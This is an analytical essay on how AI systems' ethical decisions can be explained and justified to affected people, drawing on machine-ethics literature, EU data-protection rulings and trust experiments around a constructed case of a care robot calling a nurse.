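# Explaining AI ethical decisions to people: reasons, emotion, responsibility and good interaction

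## What counts as an ethical decision by a machine, and what explaining it means

An ethical decision by a machine is a choice by an AI system that helps or harms someone, or that puts one moral norm above another. It counts as ethical whether or not anything in the software represents it as moral. A program that ranks patients for a scarce treatment makes ethical decisions even if it processes only blood values and waiting times. Explaining such a decision means telling the people concerned why the system chose as it did. The affected person is the person subject to the decision. An operator works with the system, a deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or bank, and a developer is the organisation that built it.

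Philosophers have often used narrower notions of an ethical decision. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) sorts artificial agents into four kinds. Ethical impact agents merely have effects that matter morally, like a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the main example. An ethical decision in the wide sense can come from any of the four. The kind of agent matters little to the person harmed, but it greatly affects the explanation she can get, because only explicit and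 full ethical agents have a moral principle to cite.

Doing nothing can also be an ethical decision. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) would not let a machine decide on its own where ethicists disagree about the right course. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reply to such proposals that not acting also has a moral side, and point to the debate over active and passive euthanasia. Their reply seems right, at least for a machine already in use. A robot that does nothing when a patient skips her medicine has taken one of the options open to it, and her family may well ask why.

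### Three kinds of system

Some systems apply explicit ethical rules. The best-known early example is Nao, a small humanoid robot that Anderson and Anderson programmed to remind patients to take their medicine. Nao can remind the patient, accept a refusal, or notify an overseer, usually a doctor. It weighs three duties: to bring the patient the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's autonomy. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes the scoring in a mild case, where the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable and she does not want it now. Notifying the overseer scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit and −2 on autonomy. Not notifying scores 0, −1 and +2. Ethicists judge that the robot should not notify, and a learning program derives a general rule that fits this verdict and those on other cases. The developers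 then build the rule into the robot's software.

So a system can have explicit rules that no person wrote. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) distinguishes top-down designs, which implement an ethical theory, from bottom-up designs, which learn ethical behaviour from data, and from hybrids, which learn some of what they need and then apply it top-down. Nao is a hybrid by that definition. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a more recent hybrid, in which a reasoning unit is added to an agent that learns by trial and reward. The design is based on the idea that rewards alone tend to make rightness depend only on consequences.

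Other systems are models trained to score or classify. A bank's model gives each loan applicant a score, a court's model estimates each defendant's risk of reoffending, and an official or a fixed threshold then determines the decision. These models learn statistical patterns from past cases. They usually contain no moral rule, and in Moor's terms most are ethical impact agents. They are also largely missing from the literature on ethical machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in 49 papers, but they included only systems explicitly sensitive to ethical variables and papers mainly about ethical behaviour. Ordinary credit scorers meet neither criterion, although far more people have encountered them than have encountered ethical robots.

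A language model is trained on large amounts of text and answers in words. It can recommend whether to tell a family what a dying man wanted kept secret, and it can act on that recommendation if a developer connects it to other software. Nobody wrote down the rule that produces its choices, which is also true of a scoring model, but a language model will give a fluent reason whenever someone asks for one. That reason is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the choice.

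### Machine ethics and explainable AI

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose own behaviour is morally acceptable. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers. Anderson and Anderson date the term to 2000, though Mitchell Waldrop had used it in a magazine article in 1987. Researchers held the first symposium on it in 2005. In 2007 Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic, and in 2010 Anderson and Anderson presented Nao as the first robot to act on an ethical principle. They included explanation in the project from the start, because a robot that works from a principle can cite it when asked to justify itself.

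Explainable AI aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build, use or oversee them. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could already list which of its hand-coded rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks have no such rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. Interest grew in the 2010s with public worry about bias in sentencing and credit decisions. Many current methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, or change the inputs slightly and observe how the output changes. These methods are not specific to moral decisions and work equally well for a model that sorts photographs.

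In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue for joining the two fields. Their example is a hospital robot with a limited battery that serves up to three patients and must choose between answering a request and recharging. A request may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation. Patients can't tell the robot which requests are urgent, because they would be tempted to call everything urgent, so it has to rely on probabilities. If the robot only maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), it may go and recharge while a patient is dying, because several others may need resuscitation later. Baum and colleagues conclude that moral principles have to constrain the choice. But the principles refer to facts the robot lacks, such as whether this request is the urgent one, so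 even a robot with good principles will sometimes do the wrong thing. Good behaviour is therefore not enough for people to trust the robot, which must also be able to give its reasons.

They propose that one process should yield both the decision and the explanation. For every situation that might obtain, and every principle that would apply in it, the system builds a small argument for the options which the principle permits. The argument's weight is the probability of the situation multiplied by the relevance of the principle. The weights behind each option are then added up, together with its expected utility:

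score(option) = Σ [P(situation) × relevance(principle)] + expected utility(option)

The robot takes the option with the highest score and stores the arguments. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that the request is for resuscitation, which falls under a principle with relevance 100, and a 90% chance that it is trivial and the battery is too low, which falls under a principle with relevance 5 that favours recharging. Multiplying chance by relevance gives 10 for answering and 4.5 for recharging, so the robot answers unless recharging has a utility more than 5.5 higher. If the chance of an emergency falls to 2%, answering gets 2 and recharging 4.9, so with equal utilities the robot leaves to recharge.

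Baum and colleagues accept that result. Their method cannot guarantee that the robot will always try to save a life, and they say that settings such as autonomous weapons need stricter constraints. They claim that the robot's behaviour is always justifiable, but the justification is only as good as the principles and weights someone put in. They also leave open how to turn the stored arguments into an explanation that a patient could use. In later work, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) outlines robots that can both explain and justify their decisions, and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) does related work for planning agents that follow written policies. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) counts a medical system's inability to explain itself to patients, families or doctors as a ground for contesting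 it.

### Explanation, justification and blame

An explanation describes why the system decided as it did, while a justification gives the norm or value that the decision served and that made it right or acceptable. For example, "the model refused the loan because the applicant's income was below the threshold" is an explanation, and "refusing was right because the repayments would have ruined him" is a justification. A decision can have an accurate explanation and still be indefensible, or have a good justification even though the system reached it by accident.

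A faithful explanation reports what actually drove the decision, while a plausible one sounds convincing to the listener. If a hiring model rejected a woman because of her postcode but the letter to her cites a lack of experience, the letter is plausible but unfaithful. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal. When a trained model makes the decision, one could reconstruct the arguments afterwards, but the result might be a *post hoc* rationalisation that does not reflect the true reasons. They leave the problem to future research. The same problem affects Moor's recommendation to judge a robot's ethical competence above all by how persuasive its justifications are, compared with those of good human decision makers. A system could pass this test with arguments that had no part in its choices. This was perhaps a remote worry in 2007, when a robot that could argue at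 all was hypothetical, but it is pressing for language models.

Moral responsibility also differs from legal liability. Someone who is morally responsible for a harm is open to blame for it, while someone who is liable has a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective robot even if everyone in the company took reasonable care. Tolmeijer and colleagues also distinguish accountability from responsibility in machines, following the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. In their terms, an agent is accountable for a morally significant event if it is the source of that event, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. On this view a robot could be accountable without being responsible, which leaves open whether any person is responsible in its place (the responsibility gap).

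### A care robot calls the nurse

The following case is constructed, though Nao is a real precedent for it. A care robot in a private home offers an elderly patient her heart medicine, and she refuses. The robot can wait an hour, remind her again, or call the nurse against her wish. It calls the nurse, and tells him about the refusal and the reason she gave. At that moment it had these facts:

- The medicine is due at 8 in the morning and 8 in the evening, and she had missed the dose of the evening before.
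- Her doctor had entered "considerable" as the greatest harm a missed dose could do, and fourteen hours as the time until that harm could set in. Counted from the evening, the limit was 10 a.m.
- She refused at 8.10 a.m. She said that the tablets made her dizzy and that she did not want the nurse involved.
- The nurse needs about forty minutes to reach the house.
- Nothing on file cast doubt on her mental capacity. Nothing showed whether she understood what a second missed dose could do, either.

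Three norms conflict. Her health is a reason to get the medicine into her, or at least to have someone qualified see her. Her right to refuse treatment is a reason to leave her alone, perhaps after one more reminder. Her privacy is a reason not to pass on what she said in her own home to someone she wanted kept out of it. The timing makes the choice harder to defend than it first looks. If the robot had waited until 9.10 to call, the nurse could have arrived at 9.50, ten minutes before the limit. She might want to argue about whether ten minutes is enough of a margin.

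Any of the three kinds of system could have produced the call. A rule might have ranked preventing harm above autonomy, a trained model might have put her risk above a threshold, or a language model might have chosen to call based on the situation. Even with explicit rules, the verdict depends on their wording. The principle in Anderson and Anderson's 2010 article lets a robot challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm, which supports the call if the danger was already near enough at 8.10. Hooker and Kim quote a version from the Andersons' work that also requires the patient's decision to be less than "fully autonomous", roughly meaning that she lacks information or is under pressure, in pain or irrationally afraid. The dizziness or a poor grasp of the risk might meet that condition, but the robot had too little information to settle either, so this version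 did not clearly permit the call.

Explaining the call to her, and to anyone else with a claim to know, takes these steps in order:

1. Decide who is owed an explanation.
2. Choose what to say: causes, reasons or a justification.
3. Produce the explanation from the system.
4. Test whether the stated reason is the real one.
5. Take account of how the listener feels.
6. Work out who is responsible, morally and in law, and whom people are likely to blame.
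7. Check that people understand the decision and can challenge it.

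## Deciding who is owed an explanation, and why

When the care robot calls the nurse against the patient's wish, the patient may want to know why. The nurse, a daughter who hears about the visit, or an auditor who finds the call in the log may also ask. They do not all have the same claim to an answer. What each is owed depends on what explanations are for, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Trust when the machine lacks information

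Baum and colleagues use their hospital robot, which has to guess how urgent each request is, against researchers who think that morally good behaviour gives people all the grounds for trust they need. With one unstated premise added (the third), their argument is:

1. A machine that acts on incomplete information will sometimes do the wrong thing, however good its principles are.
2. People who see only the behaviour cannot tell such a mistake from bad principles or a defect.
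3. People can justifiably trust a machine only if they can tell these apart.
4. So they need access to its reasons as well as good behaviour.

The second premise has some support from experience. Baum and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, where even experts had great difficulty working out what the cars' software did. In such cases investigators have to tell deliberate misconduct from malfunction.

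The third premise is weaker. People trust pills that have passed their trials even if nobody knows how they work, and they might trust a robot with a long record of good results in the same way. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, accepts this for pills but not for decisions where people expect fair treatment. He distinguishes trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a thing that fails is disappointed, while someone who trusted a person can feel betrayed. He borrows the philosopher Karen Jones's definition of a trustworthy person as someone who is competent at the task and treats the fact that another person is counting on her as a compelling reason to do it. A device can be competent, but only the people and institutions around it can meet the second condition. A good average result does not show that they treated a particular applicant fairly.

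This answer saves the argument but changes who should get the explanation. If a competent auditor examined the robot's reasons and certified it, the patient's trust could be warranted even if she never heard those reasons. Speith (2024) adds, in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, that an explanation can help locate defects in a machine's moral capacities after an unacceptable outcome. Developers and auditors can use that information, but a patient usually can't.

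### Answering to the person affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues more directly that an explanation is owed to the person affected by a decision, whom he calls the responsibility patient. Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people are responsible only for what they control and knowingly do, which already gives anyone who uses AI a reason to understand it. Coeckelbergh's additional reason rests on the premises that only humans can be responsible, that responsibility includes answerability (the duty to give reasons to those affected when they ask), and that someone who acts on a recommendation she cannot explain has no reasons to give. People who use AI to make decisions therefore need systems transparent enough to let them give those reasons. A judge who lengthens a sentence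 because of a risk score, without knowing how the software reached it, fails in this duty to the defendant even if the score is accurate.

Coeckelbergh places the duty to answer on a human being and treats whatever the machine can output about itself only as material for that answer. The answer need not give a complete causal chain, since people do not normally give or expect one. The person answering has to select what the other wants and needs to know, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking those affected what that is. Others may ask on behalf of someone who cannot. He thinks society should reconsider whether to automate so much where machines act too fast for anyone to answer in time, as in high-frequency trading or missile defence.

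Coeckelbergh assumes that machines cannot be responsible and acknowledges that he does not defend this assumption. It matters less than it might seem, because even if a robot could be responsible, the hospital that put it on the ward would still have made a choice that affects patients, and they could still ask about that choice.

It is harder to identify the person who should answer for the call to the nurse. Nobody decided at 8.10 a.m. to make it. The doctor had entered "considerable" and fourteen hours, a developer had built the software that turned those entries into a call, and a care company had installed the robot. Each can answer for part of the decision. The argument shows that somebody must be able to answer for all of it, but not who, so the care company should name that person before the robot enters anyone's home.

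### Reciprocity between the decider and the person affected

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, start from the person who decides. They draw on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, for whom a moral duty has authority over both parties or over neither. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on merit must accept that, if she were the bank employee and he the applicant, he could demand the same of her. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

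1. A moral duty holds between two parties only if they could in principle change places and can share the reasons behind it.
2. A machine cannot change places with a person. It is not mortal or insecure, and it does not justify its conduct by moral norms as people do.
3. So where a machine assists with a decision, the moral relationship has to hold between the human operator and the person affected.
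4. An operator who approves an opaque recommendation can offer no reason except that the AI produced it.
5. So operators need explanations that let them adopt the machine's reasons as their own, or reject them.

Brand and Nannini prefer a duty to explain over a right to an explanation. The difference matters in practice because people have to know they have a right before they can claim it. A patient who doesn't know that a fourteen-hour limit played any part in the decision will not ask about it, but a care company with a duty to explain would tell her anyway.

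The first premise is Kantian, and not everyone will accept it. Brand and Nannini themselves contrast it with David Hume's view that duties rest on social contracts and relations of power. One objection is that young children cannot change places with adults either, yet adults have duties to them. Brand and Nannini reply that the comparison with children does not apply, because a machine in a decision-making role always replaces a fully rational adult, such as a bank employee.

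Fully automated decisions are a bigger problem, because there is no operator to adopt the reasons. On a strict reading, the argument would rule them out wherever a moral duty is at stake, and no later explanation would change that. On a milder reading, people can adopt the reasons in advance. The doctor and the care company can examine an explicit rule, approve it and stand by it when the robot applies it. They can't do this for a language model that works out its reasons case by case.

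Even where there is an operator, an explanation may not help them. Brand and Nannini cite studies in which explanations did not necessarily improve users' understanding or their ability to use the system. They also warn that laboratory studies with paid participants miss much of what happens in real organisations, where hierarchy may discourage staff from questioning the machine.

### A duty that other duties can outweigh

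Cheon combines the patient's claim and the operator's. He takes the term "explicability" from Luciano Floridi and his colleagues, who use it to mean both that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for how it works. Cheon proposes a prima facie duty to make learned models explicable when people use them in morally significant situations. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. In medical ethics, the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice bind in the same way.

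The duty to explain has two purposes. The recipient of a decision needs an explanation so that her trust is warranted. The person who makes the decision with the system needs one to keep her autonomy, because she cannot sensibly accept or reject advice she does not understand. Developers bear the duty first, since only they can directly make a system explicable. The organisations that order these systems must demand that developers make them explicable, and regulators must ensure that they are.

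Cheon lists several things that can outweigh the duty to explain. A more accurate but opaque model may be the right choice for a diagnosis where errors are grave. In emergencies there may be no time for detailed explanations. A full account of a hiring decision may expose sensitive facts about applicants. Explicability can also conflict with fairness, when a simple and readable model relies on variables that closely track race or gender. He says the legitimacy of any such trade-off depends on whether the people affected accept or consent to it.

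A duty with so many exceptions is easy to accept but also to evade, since a bank can always cite accuracy as a reason not to explain. The consent condition offers some protection, but the emergency exception seems too broad. Lack of time excuses a robot from explaining before it calls for help at 8.10, but the care company can still explain the call to the patient at noon.

### Robbins's case against a principle of explicability

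The best-known attack comes from Scott Robbins. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) accepts that some decisions need explanations, but argues that the need comes from the decision and the harm it can do, whoever or whatever makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but when she suddenly starts to dance, he may ask why and accept a shrug. He thinks it would be a mistake to require children in general to be explicable. This seems right, and defenders can accept it with little change to their view, because Cheon already limits the duty to morally significant uses. It also means that the patient can demand an explanation for the call to the nurse, but hardly for the robot's route to the kitchen.

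Robbins also fears that a general principle would forbid useful systems. One of his examples is software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He claims that it cannot cause harm, because any arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. But it could do harm if, as he worries in a footnote, operators come to assume there is no arrest unless the software reports one, and then miss cases they would have caught alone. Still, counting missed arrests would reveal that harm better than explaining each alert, which supports his wider point that some opaque systems need testing more than explaining.

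Robbins's most original argument is the "catch" in his title. An explanation of a loan refusal is useful only if someone can check whether the considerations it gives are acceptable. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that no decision that needs an explanation should be left to a machine-learning system, which is a stricter position than many of the people he criticises hold.

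Knowing which considerations count does not always mean being able to write the rule, and this is the weak point in Robbins's argument. The ethicists behind the medication robot Nao could name three duties and judge single cases, but they needed a learning program to find a general rule that fitted their verdicts. Similarly, a bank may know that income should count and skin colour should not, but not know how to weigh income against a history of late payments. An explanation would still let the bank overturn a refusal based on skin colour. Robbins could reply that developers should put the learned weights into an explicit rule, as they did with Nao, and he is right where such a rule performs as well as the opaque model.

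Robbins also denies that the explanation should go to the person affected. He thinks its moral purpose is meaningful human control, by which he means that someone can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the machine's decision. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income cannot judge whether they were high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer can. Cheon replies that control is only one of two purposes, and that an explanation can be necessary for the applicant without being sufficient. A simpler reply is that the applicant may know that the bank has her debts wrong. Similarly, the care robot's patient may know that she took the evening tablet from an old packet, but she has no reason to mention it unless someone tells her that the robot counted a missed dose. Robbins grants that explanations to the person affected can serve other ethical goals, including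 correcting wrong decisions, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks.

### People are opaque too

Another objection is that people cannot fully explain their moral decisions either. Much of what influences a person's decision never becomes conscious, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be made up, even though she believes them. If society accepts human decisions anyway, it seems unfair to demand fuller explanations from machines.

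Coeckelbergh agrees in part, since he would not ask more of the people who build and use AI than of anyone else. But people ask a judge for reasons that she will stand behind and that a higher court can test, not for a causal history of her brain. If those reasons are bad, the court can overturn the sentence whatever went through her mind. Answerability requires only reasons of this kind, so it survives the objection. The objection is more serious for Brand and Nannini's argument, which requires operators to know and adopt the reasons on which they act, because it gives grounds to doubt that people often do.

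There are also reasons to expect a fuller explanation from a machine than from a judge. A single model can decide thousands of cases, so a hidden defect in it can do more damage than one judge's prejudice. Engineers can also rerun a model with one fact changed to see whether the outcome changes, which nobody can do with a judge.

### The law in the European Union

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives individuals a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a credit score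 is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. So the company that computes the score can fall under Article 22 even though a different company turns the customer away.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The SCHUFA judgment left open how much information that is, and a small dispute in Austria settled much of this question. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, and the case later reached the CJEU as C-203/22.

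The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. The company gives this description instead of disclosing the algorithm. If it believes the information contains a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which then balances the interests on both sides.

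The ruling therefore conflicts with Robbins's view of who should receive the explanation. It gives the explanation to the person subject to the decision so that they can challenge it. But it does not seem to require a justification, so a company could apparently comply by accurately describing how it reached a decision that nobody could defend.

It is uncertain whether Article 22 covers the care robot. No human took part in the decision to call the nurse, but a lawyer could dispute whether an unwanted visit affects the patient as significantly as a refused contract. The care company would be wise to answer the patient as if Article 22 applied.

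Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from certain high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. A person who is significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so a deployer should not assume either that the right already applies or that the postponement covers it. The answer depends on the amended text, as does whether a given care robot is on the list.

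### Who may ask about the care robot's call

The patient has the strongest claim to an explanation, because the decision affected her and the data are hers. The nurse needs one because he has to decide what to do when he arrives, which is the reason Robbins gives. An auditor examines the system on behalf of patients and the public.

The daughter's position is the most delicate. Coeckelbergh lets others demand reasons on behalf of someone who cannot ask, but nothing on file suggests that her mother, the patient, can't ask for herself. A truthful answer even to "Why did the nurse come this morning?" would reveal that her mother had refused her medicine. The care company can explain to the daughter how the robot works in general and refer her to her mother for the rest.

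The table gives sensible defaults for this case. National rules on medical confidentiality may be stricter, and they take precedence.

| Who asks | What they may ask | What privacy forbids telling them |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why the robot called although she had refused; which facts about her it used, including the missed evening dose and the fourteen-hour limit; why it did not wait; how she can correct a fact or object | Other people's data, such as which patient the nurse had to leave in order to come |
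| Nurse | Which dose she refused and when; how close the time limit was; whether she mentioned symptoms such as dizziness; what the robot could not establish, such as whether she understood the risk | Anything she said or did at home that has no bearing on the medicine or her safety |
| Family | What the robot is for; in what kinds of situation it calls a nurse; who at the care company answers for it | That she refused, what she said, which medicines she takes and how ill she is, unless she agrees or the person asking is her legal representative |
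| Auditor | Which rule or model produced the call; who set each value; the log of this call and of similar ones; how often such calls proved unnecessary | Her name, address and exact words, wherever coded records are enough for the audit |

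## Choosing what to say: causes, reasons or justification

A person who asks why the care robot called the nurse can get three kinds of answer. A cause is a fact that produced the decision, such as "the log had no entry for last night's dose". A reason gives the purpose of the act, such as "so that someone could see you before the missed medicine harmed you". A justification appeals to a norm, such as "preventing serious harm comes before privacy here". Causes and reasons are both parts of an explanation. All three answers can be sound even when the decision is a mistake. Suppose a home blood-pressure monitor reads 190 because the cuff is loose, and it alerts a doctor against its owner's wish although she is in no danger. The sensor did read 190, preventing a stroke is a sensible purpose, and preventing serious harm may well matter more than privacy.

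### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, whether good or bad, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood so that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. John knows that his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk, so his motive explains the donation but does not justify it.

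Machines may not have motivating reasons, and Babic and colleagues think that they generally have no discernible motivations. In a robot that weighs explicit duties, as Nao does, the nearest equivalent to a motivating reason is the duty that decided the choice, which a log can record. A scoring model has no purpose of its own, so "to prevent harm" describes what the doctor and the care company were trying to do. If a language model states a purpose, someone has to test whether that purpose affected the choice.

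Malle, in *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, summarises research in which people explained robots' behaviour with reasons, but preferred to cite beliefs rather than desires. A belief such as "I had no record of last night's dose" would therefore suit a robot better than a desire such as "I wanted to keep you safe".

### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues claim that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand it. They call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

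They turn to justification partly because they think the usual explanation tools fail. LIME, a widely used tool, explains a refused loan by fitting a simple linear model that gives the same answer for that applicant. The simple model's coefficients can then be used to tell him, for example, how much more income he would have needed. But a linear model that matches a curved one at one point cannot match it everywhere, so the next applicant gets different coefficients, and neither set shows how the original model works. In the terms of Babic and colleagues, LIME is meant to give a motivating reason but does not.

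Babic and colleagues support their own view with comparisons. Like Cheon, they accept that people can trust a pill without knowing how it works, and they give paracetamol as an example. They also point to American appeals courts, which review a trial judge's stated reasons and not her motives. Understanding can even destroy trust. They imagine a transparent program for allocating organs that is fair except that it cuts patients' chances by a tenth if they drive red sports cars, and nobody who understood this program would trust it.

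The sports car example shows that transparency is not enough for trust, but also why people need some of it. Without transparency, a driver low in the queue could receive a plausible justification about medical need and chances of survival. Only someone who knew which facts the program used could tell him that the justification was incomplete.

The comparison with courts has a similar gap. Babic and colleagues grant that an appeals court would care about evidence that the judge took a bribe, but treat this as an extreme exception. However, the court can act on a bribe only if someone discovers it, and the equivalent of a bribe is hard to discover in an opaque model. Motives also matter because trust concerns future decisions. John could truthfully tell the transfusion service that hospitals need blood, which is a good normative reason to donate. The service would still want to know his motive,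 because that motive makes him most likely to donate when he thinks he is infected.

The claim is hardest to reconcile with the paper's own example of a justification. Tom is waiting for a kidney and wants to know why a program has put him low in the queue. Babic and colleagues would weigh his need, the likely success of a transplant and his expected survival against those of other patients. They add that someone may hold that race should never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. But whether race entered the calculation is a question about what caused the decision.

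Babic and colleagues then imagine an extreme queue. The first fifty patients are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the next fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom is 57th. They find this order hard to justify, but say that one could try to defend it if a series of coin flips had produced it. That defence works only if the coin flips took place, so anyone who justifies a decision by its process needs a faithful explanation of at least part of that process.

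A narrower version of the claim is defensible. People can trust a model without knowing how every part of it works, but they need enough evidence about what drives its decisions to rule out forbidden factors and to confirm that the norm in the justification had some effect. The reliability requirement provides some of this evidence. It is easier to meet for a painkiller, where trials can measure relief, than for a call to the nurse, where people may disagree about whether the call succeeded.

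Babic and colleagues argue more convincingly that explanations often address the wrong question. A hospital that uses a model to predict when patients will die has to decide whether to tell them, and explaining how the model computed the date does not help with that decision.

### How justifications affect trust

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* starts from the fact that a robot following one norm will sometimes violate another, and that some people will disapprove whichever it chooses. Its three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, demonstrated, replicated and generalised one effect. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when the observer morally disagreed with what the robot had done.

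The paper's interpretation is that people blame the robot for the particular act that violated a norm, but also value its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. On this view, the patient may still think the robot was wrong to call the nurse, but be willing to keep it because it evidently took her privacy into account. Malle lists the same effect of justifications among his main results, for human agents as well as robots.

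Malle also divides trust into performance trust, which covers competence and reliability, and moral trust, which covers being ethical, transparent and benevolent. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that a robot's violations of integrity reduced moral trust more, while violations of competence affected performance trust. Passing on what a patient wanted kept private looks more like a violation of integrity, so the "competence" that a justification demonstrates here is probably competence in handling norms, which proof that the robot's clock was accurate would not demonstrate.

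These results support justifications over bare explanations, but they should not make a designer too confident. A sample of thousands can detect a small effect, so the large sample does not show how much trust a justification wins back. The participants were also observers, and a patient who has just had an unwanted visitor may be less forgiving. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes mixed results in the wider research for the usual ways of repairing trust, including apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Researchers have supposed that explanations repair trust by informing the listener. If naming a norm matters more, that might explain some of the mixed results, since some explanations mention a norm and others don't.

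People also notice when a justification is missing. Delphi is a generative AI model trained to answer moral questions. Study participants consulted it either through a humanlike robot or on a website, and in both forms it scored high on moral competence and perceived morality. It fell short because it did not justify its moral decisions. Participants considered it trustworthy but hesitated to rely on such systems in future. Neither form gave justifications, so the comparison can't show whether adding them would have removed the hesitation.

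### Justifications that do not fit a robot

A justification that works for a person may fail when a robot gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, showed American participants a picture of a person or a Nao robot offering them a cookie. In half of the scenarios, the offer included two dollars for eating it. The person or robot always gave the same justification, that it had been eating with friends and had some cookies left over. Participants then decided whether to eat the cookie and rated the offerer's intentions, the story's plausibility and their own trust.

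The 292 participants in the final sample rated the story's plausibility on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it an average of 5.45 when it came from a person and 2.75 when it came from the robot. Those who found it less plausible trusted the offerer less, suspected worse intentions and were less likely to eat the cookie. Implausibility was associated with lower moral trust and lower performance trust about equally, although Lebrun and colleagues had expected it to damage moral trust more.

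Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it independently, so part of the link could run the other way, since people who already trust robots may be more willing to believe their stories. They also measured plausibility with a single question, and a free cookie is very different from a medical decision. Still, the finding gives designers a reason to avoid explaining a robot's actions with human motives. "I was worried about you all night" sounds natural from a daughter but may sound odd from a care robot. An explanation that cites a norm the care company has adopted is easier to believe.

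### Trust that the system has not earned

The main danger is that a justification can win back trust that the system does not deserve. Suppose a software fault makes the care robot treat every refusal as an emergency, and this morning the fault happens to produce a defensible call to the nurse. The patient hears that preventing serious harm comes before privacy. She disagrees, but decides that the robot has sensible priorities and keeps it. A week later she declines a vitamin pill, and the robot calls the nurse again. The justification stated a sound norm, but that norm did not cause the first call. A faithful account of the cause would have exposed the fault.

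Some advice on making machines acceptable increases this danger. Indurkhya, in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, compares machines with medical triage, the sorting of patients by how much they would benefit from immediate care. People accept triage when trained staff follow an algorithm, but they are reluctant to accept moral choices from a machine that runs one. He concludes that machines need "psychologically compelling" explanations, even when they decided by calculating probabilities. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (2022) claims that the plausibility of an explanation determines whether it fosters trust. Both may be right about what persuades people, but a developer who revises a robot's messages until users accept them will make the messages persuasive without necessarily making them true.

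People sometimes trust someone more for giving a convenient story. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) describes an experiment in which a tax accountant was accused of deliberately filing a return improperly. Participants trusted the accountant more after a denial that blamed office politics than after an apology. Denial may help robots less, since Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. But a justification does not deny the act, so it may not arouse the same suspicion.

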